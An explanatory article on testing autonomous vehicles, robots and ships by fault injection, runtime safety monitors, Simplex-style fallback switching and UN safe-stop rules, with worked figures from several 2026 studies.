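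Testers then run the scenario with and without the fault, keeping the traffic, starting positions and random numbers the same. If the car also drags the dummy in the run without the fault, the injected fault did not cause the dragging. Testers also need evidence that the fault took effect, because blanking a camera tests very little if the software had already stopped using it.

Finally, they score detection, response and outcome separately, because each pattern of results calls for a different repair.

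| Problem detected | Fallback started | Safe outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The plan worked |
| Yes | Yes | No | The fallback was wrong for the situation, too weak or too late |
| Yes | No | No | Detection did not trigger the fallback |
| No | No | Yes | The fault was harmless, or the system was lucky |
| No | No | No | The monitor missed the problem |

The Cruise collision belongs in the second row. Merely detecting the collision sooner would not have helped.

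### Faulty commands on a simulated highway

Tsai and Hariri, at the University of Arizona, simulated a car that could drive safely and still fail at its job, which was to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal within a fuel budget. They corrupted the planner's commands so that the car missed checkpoints, entered restricted zones or used up its budget. Some faults lasted, while others partly cleared.

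Their monitor predicts the effects of each command several steps ahead, before the car carries it out. If it predicts that the car would drive unsafely or could no longer finish its mission, it rejects the command. A fallback controller then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. They compared this setup with others, running each one 108 times with the same traffic and faults.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission problems detected | Fallbacks per run |
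|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Driving safety only, looking ahead | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Both, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

*Four of the six arrangements, from Tsai and Hariri. The completion rates have margins of error of 8 or 9 percentage points.*

The third row shows why detection and outcome need separate scores. That monitor detected many problems and started the fallback about 30 times per run, yet the car completed no more missions than without a monitor. By the time a rule was broken, it was often too late to save the mission.

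The new monitor did much better. Since 44% of missions succeeded without any monitor, it prevented about half of the failures. But the test favored it, because the three types of fault correspond to the three mission rules it checks. The monitors for driving safety had no information about those rules and could not have detected a breach. The experiment shows that a monitor can enforce rules it is given, which is useful, but not how it would handle a problem outside those rules.

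Tsai and Hariri also measured false rejections in runs without faults. The monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how many steps ahead it checked. It rejected 8% at four steps, the setting they recommend. The car completed between 67% and 100% of these missions, depending on the setting. All the completion rates are multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been as few as six runs per setting. They report no matching runs without the monitor, so it is unclear whether false rejections caused any of the incomplete missions.

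When the monitor looked further ahead, it detected fewer future problems, but the car completed more missions. With faults present, a monitor that looked one step ahead detected 97% of future problems, and the car completed 52% of its missions. At four steps, detection fell to 86% and completion rose to 72%. A developer who chose the setting by detection score alone would have ended up with the lowest completion rate.

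Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed runs, and the fallback had started in all of them. In 24 runs, the car failed to meet the basic requirements for safe driving, and 21 runs took place in dense traffic. A controller that can only keep its lane and slow down has few ways out of dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main weakness was recovery, not detection. This seems mostly right, although the monitor detected the problem late or not at all in nine runs.

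### Robots that never met the challenge

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected eight kinds of fault into a simulated two-armed robot, running each kind 200 times. The robot had six tasks, such as passing a block from one arm to the other, using a hammer and opening a microwave. Two learned models, one of which also followed written instructions, took turns controlling it.

In 699 of the 1,600 runs with a fault, the robot broke at least one safety requirement, for instance by releasing an object in the wrong place. In another 531, it encountered the intended challenge and broke no requirement. In the remaining 370, there was no confirmation that it had encountered the challenge.

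Those 370 runs are not evidence of safety. Suppose the fault makes one arm let go too early during a handover. If the robot drops the block before the handover begins, the run doesn't test how it copes with an early release. Counting every run without a violation as safe would give a pass rate of 56%, but the pass rate was 43% among the 1,230 runs that met the challenge.

The distinction also changes which faults look most dangerous.

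| Fault | Runs that met the challenge, of 200 | Runs that broke a requirement | Share of all runs | Share of runs that met the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early release in a handover | 200 | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Gripper command changed | 103 | 76 | 38% | 74% |
| Object moved | 116 | 68 | 34% | 59% |
| Target hidden from the camera | 150 | 85 | 43% | 57% |
| Arm delayed | 163 | 68 | 34% | 42% |
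| Friction changed | 166 | 68 | 34% | 41% |
| Target left out of the instruction | 166 | 67 | 34% | 40% |
| Roles swapped in the instruction | 166 | 67 | 34% | 40% |

*Counts from Tian and colleagues.*

The robot encountered the changed gripper command in only about half the runs, but when it did, it usually broke a requirement. Hiding the target looks slightly worse than changing the gripper command when failures are counted as a percentage of all runs, so a team that looked only at that percentage might repair the wrong thing.

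Tian and colleagues paired each of the 1,600 runs with an exact repeat and a control in which the intervention changed nothing. All the repeats matched, and none of the controls counted as a safety failure. The control result is less informative than it looks, because a run counts as a safety failure only if the robot met the injected challenge, so a robot that dropped things without any fault might not have counted. The last three faults in the table differ greatly but gave almost identical results, so the tasks and the robot's ordinary weaknesses may explain some of the violations. Robots often behaved unsafely in runs with faults, but the study does not establish how many of the 699 failures the faults caused.

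Checking only whether the robot finished its task would have missed some violations. In a separate comparison, 82 of 515 valid EAST tests ended with the task complete despite an earlier violation. In one case, the researchers changed "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot first put the container down in the wrong place, which broke a requirement, but later met the criterion for completing the original task.

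All of this took place in simulation. Tian and colleagues note that contact forces, sensors and control timing can differ on a physical robot. These differences matter especially for faults such as an early release, where a fraction of a second may determine whether the block falls.

### The moment of switching

A learned controller may drive well, but it is usually too complicated for anyone to prove that it always drives safely. The Simplex architecture, proposed in the 1990s, avoids the need for such a proof. It pairs the complicated controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, and a supervisor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state it could not recover from.

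Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review methods of this kind. The supervisor calculates a safety margin V from the car's current state and applies a simple rule:

if V ≥ δ, use the normal controller; otherwise, use the backup

Here δ is a small buffer. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, V could be

V = d − vt − v²/(2a)

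where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the braking deceleration. At 20 m/s, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 10 metres before it starts to brake and 33 metres to stop. If the supervisor checks every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks. The backup must therefore take over at least 45 metres from the obstacle.

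Engineers have to show that the backup can keep the car safe starting from any state with a non-negative margin, and that the normal controller cannot use up the buffer between two checks. If both are true, the learned controller can give any command without causing a collision, at least in the situations the calculation covers.

The proof depends on its model. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², a switch at 45 metres leads to a collision at about 14 m/s, even though the supervisor acted on time. Zheng and colleagues point out that such a guard is only as reliable as its model, and that an icy road can make the normal controller and the guard fail together if neither one's model includes it.

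Some events also make the margin negative at once. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of the same car on a dry road, the car cannot stop in time, and switching can only make the impact less severe. To stop in time, the car would have had to slow to about 16 m/s beforehand. Planners can slow the car in advance by keeping a safe continuation available for each event they treat as possible, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked van. Zheng and colleagues call these events "known unknowns", because designers know their form but not when they will happen. The method makes the car somewhat slower, and a planner that guards against every conceivable movement may hardly let it drive at all.

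Fault injection can test whether a car's supervisor switches to the backup controller early enough. Testers give the car a dangerous command at 80 metres from an obstacle, then at 70, 60 and so on, until the backup can no longer prevent a collision. If that happens at 50 metres and the supervisor switches at 45, the supervisor is switching too late. The tests should also start the backup in difficult states, such as halfway through a turn. They should leave the sensor that caused the trouble broken, because a backup that needs the same sensor may fail for the same reason as the normal controller.

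Switching out of a safe state needs as much care as switching into it. The Cruise car had been stationary for one-twentieth of a second when its software began the pullover. A proof that a car can always reach a safe state would not have prevented the injury unless it also covered the conditions for leaving that state.

Tsai and Hariri also tested their monitor with a learned controller, a highway-driving model trained by trial and error. In 36 runs with faults, the model completed 28% of its missions alone, 75% with the monitor and fallback, and 25% with a guard that checked only driving safety. The sample is small, but the improvement is large, and the model needed no retraining. However, Zheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that a learned controller may fail to develop robust skills if a guard keeps correcting its mistakes during training.

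### Safe stops under UN rules

Koopman notes that "minimal risk condition", the official term for the state a safe stop leads to, overstates how safe that state is. The stop only has to reduce the risk of a crash, and the risk may still be far from minimal.

UN Regulation No. 157, the 2021 rule on automated lane keeping, applies to cars with a driver who can take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must turn on its hazard lights and slow to a stop. The normal limit on braking during this stop is the same as in the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles.

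Regulation No. 157 already includes a basic form of fault injection. The approval authority must simulate an internal failure in at least one unit of the system and check the response, but the rule excludes tests of several failures at once. This check is useful for a failed sensor or computer, but it probably would not have exposed the weakness in Cruise's car, where no unit had failed and a wrong diagnosis combined with a mapping error.

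The broader UN rules of June 2026 leave it to manufacturers to prove that their driverless vehicles are safe. Countries that approve vehicles under the UN's 1958 agreement, including Japan and the EU countries, have six months to object to a new regulation before it takes effect, so in early December 2026 the June regulation had been adopted but was not yet in force for them.

A manufacturer's evidence should cover how the car chooses a manoeuvre as well as how it performs it. A test of a car braking smoothly and stopping on an empty shoulder shows that it can carry out a safe stop. An authority could learn more by asking what the car does if the shoulder is occupied, if its diagnosis is wrong or if someone is lying underneath it. A rule for when a car may leave a stopped state also needs to define clearly when that state begins. Cruise's software treated the first halt as a step towards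 a minimal risk condition, so a rule that applied only after the car reached that condition would have taken effect too late.

### Adapting a controller beyond its envelope

A system cannot always stop safely, and one that stops whenever conditions change may be of little use. In April 2026, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues presented SAVE, a method that adjusts a controller during operation and checks the adjusted version mathematically, in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*. They tested it on a simplified model of an autonomous ship.

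Engineers first divide the envelope into situations. In the paper's example, a situation combines the number of nearby vessels of each of two types (none, low or high) with the time to a possible collision (short or long), for 18 situations in all. Engineers then use tests to estimate the probability of moving from each situation to any other, or to a failure such as a near-collision. Software uses these probabilities to calculate the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations.

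The ship updates the probabilities as it sails. If the chance of failure rises above a set limit, SAVE finds the most dangerous situation and changes the controller so that the ship goes no further from there, for example by making an emergency stop. It then repeats the calculation and, if necessary, blocks the next most dangerous situation. In the experiment, it could block up to four situations.

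Vázquez and colleagues created 20 variants by randomly changing the probabilities to represent conditions outside the envelope, such as faster vessels. The original controller broke at least one requirement in all 20, and SAVE restored compliance in 14.

The requirements were very loose, however. The chance of having too little time to avoid a collision had to stay below 99% over 50 situations, and the chance of a near-collision had to stay below 95%. If each situation carries the same risk, a 95% chance over 50 situations means a risk per situation of

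1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

A ship could therefore meet the requirement and still have a near-collision about once in every 17 situations. The experiment shows that the calculation can find a controller that satisfies a limit. But a real ship would need a far stricter limit, and SAVE might then succeed less often.

The guarantee also applies to the model of the ship, which assumes that stopping is safe, in that a blocked situation leads to no further failures. The researchers changed the model's probabilities directly, whereas a real ship would have to learn the new ones from experience. If near-collisions became ten times as common, the ship might have several before its estimate reflected the change.

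SAVE can respond to unfamiliar conditions only if they change how often the ship moves between listed situations. A faster vessel changes this, but a drifting cable that no sensor detects might not until it causes a failure. Leahy and colleagues imagine systems that would also update their own verification after deployment, but point out that someone would then have to verify the part that does the verifying.

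### Faults that nobody thinks of

The main objection to fault injection is that people inject only the faults they can think of. Marron and colleagues argue that no list of conditions can be complete, and their argument applies equally to a list of faults. If Cruise's engineers thought the October collision was too strange to plan for, they would not have put it in a test plan either.

The best reply is to inject effects instead of causes. Smoke, mud, low sun, a loose cable and a software bug are very different, but each can leave a car without a usable camera image. A test that removes the image covers all of them, along with causes nobody has imagined. A signal between two components can go wrong in far fewer ways than the world can. It can be missing, late, frozen, wrong in value or wrong in label. Changing Cruise's collision diagnosis from "front" to "side" is a test of this kind.

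The number of tests is manageable. If a car has 12 important signals, each can go wrong in these five ways, and engineers try each fault at four different moments, then single faults require 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 tests. Testing every pair of faults on different signals, with both starting together, takes 6,600. Tian and colleagues' experiments involved more than 14,000 test records, so a simulation could cover all the pairs. Combinations of three take 110,000 tests, which is harder but still possible.

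Choosing faults at random also makes testing depend less on the testers' imagination. Tian and colleagues compared their systematic method with random choices from the same eight kinds of fault, giving each method 600 attempts. The systematic method covered more combinations of task, controller and fault, but it found 27 distinct patterns of failure, while the random method found 39. Engineers should probably use both. They could also apply the Good–Turing formula to the patterns that appeared only once, to estimate how likely the next random test is to reveal a new one. That estimate would hold only for faults chosen in the same way.

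The reply has limits. "Wrong in value" covers a very wide range of errors, and a plausible wrong value may be much more dangerous than an absurd one, which a monitor can reject. Some problems also arise outside the system's signals. The Waymo taxi that pulled over into a flooded church parking lot in Atlanta may have carried out the manoeuvre correctly, but it chose an unsafe place. Testers therefore also need to vary the surroundings of a safe stop, for example by flooding or blocking the places where a car would normally pull over.

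Testers also have to decide what counts as a good response, which Leahy and colleagues note is itself a challenge when the situation is unanticipated. For a car that has lost its cameras, stopping may be right on a quiet street but wrong on a railway crossing. A fault-injection test can show whether the car stops, but people have to judge whether stopping was appropriate.

Fault injection also doesn't show how often faults will occur. In Tian and colleagues' main test, 44% of the runs broke a safety requirement, but only because the researchers had put a fault in every run. If such a fault occurred once in 10,000 tasks and led to violations at the same rate, about one task in 23,000 would involve a violation. Estimating how often the fault occurs requires records of use.
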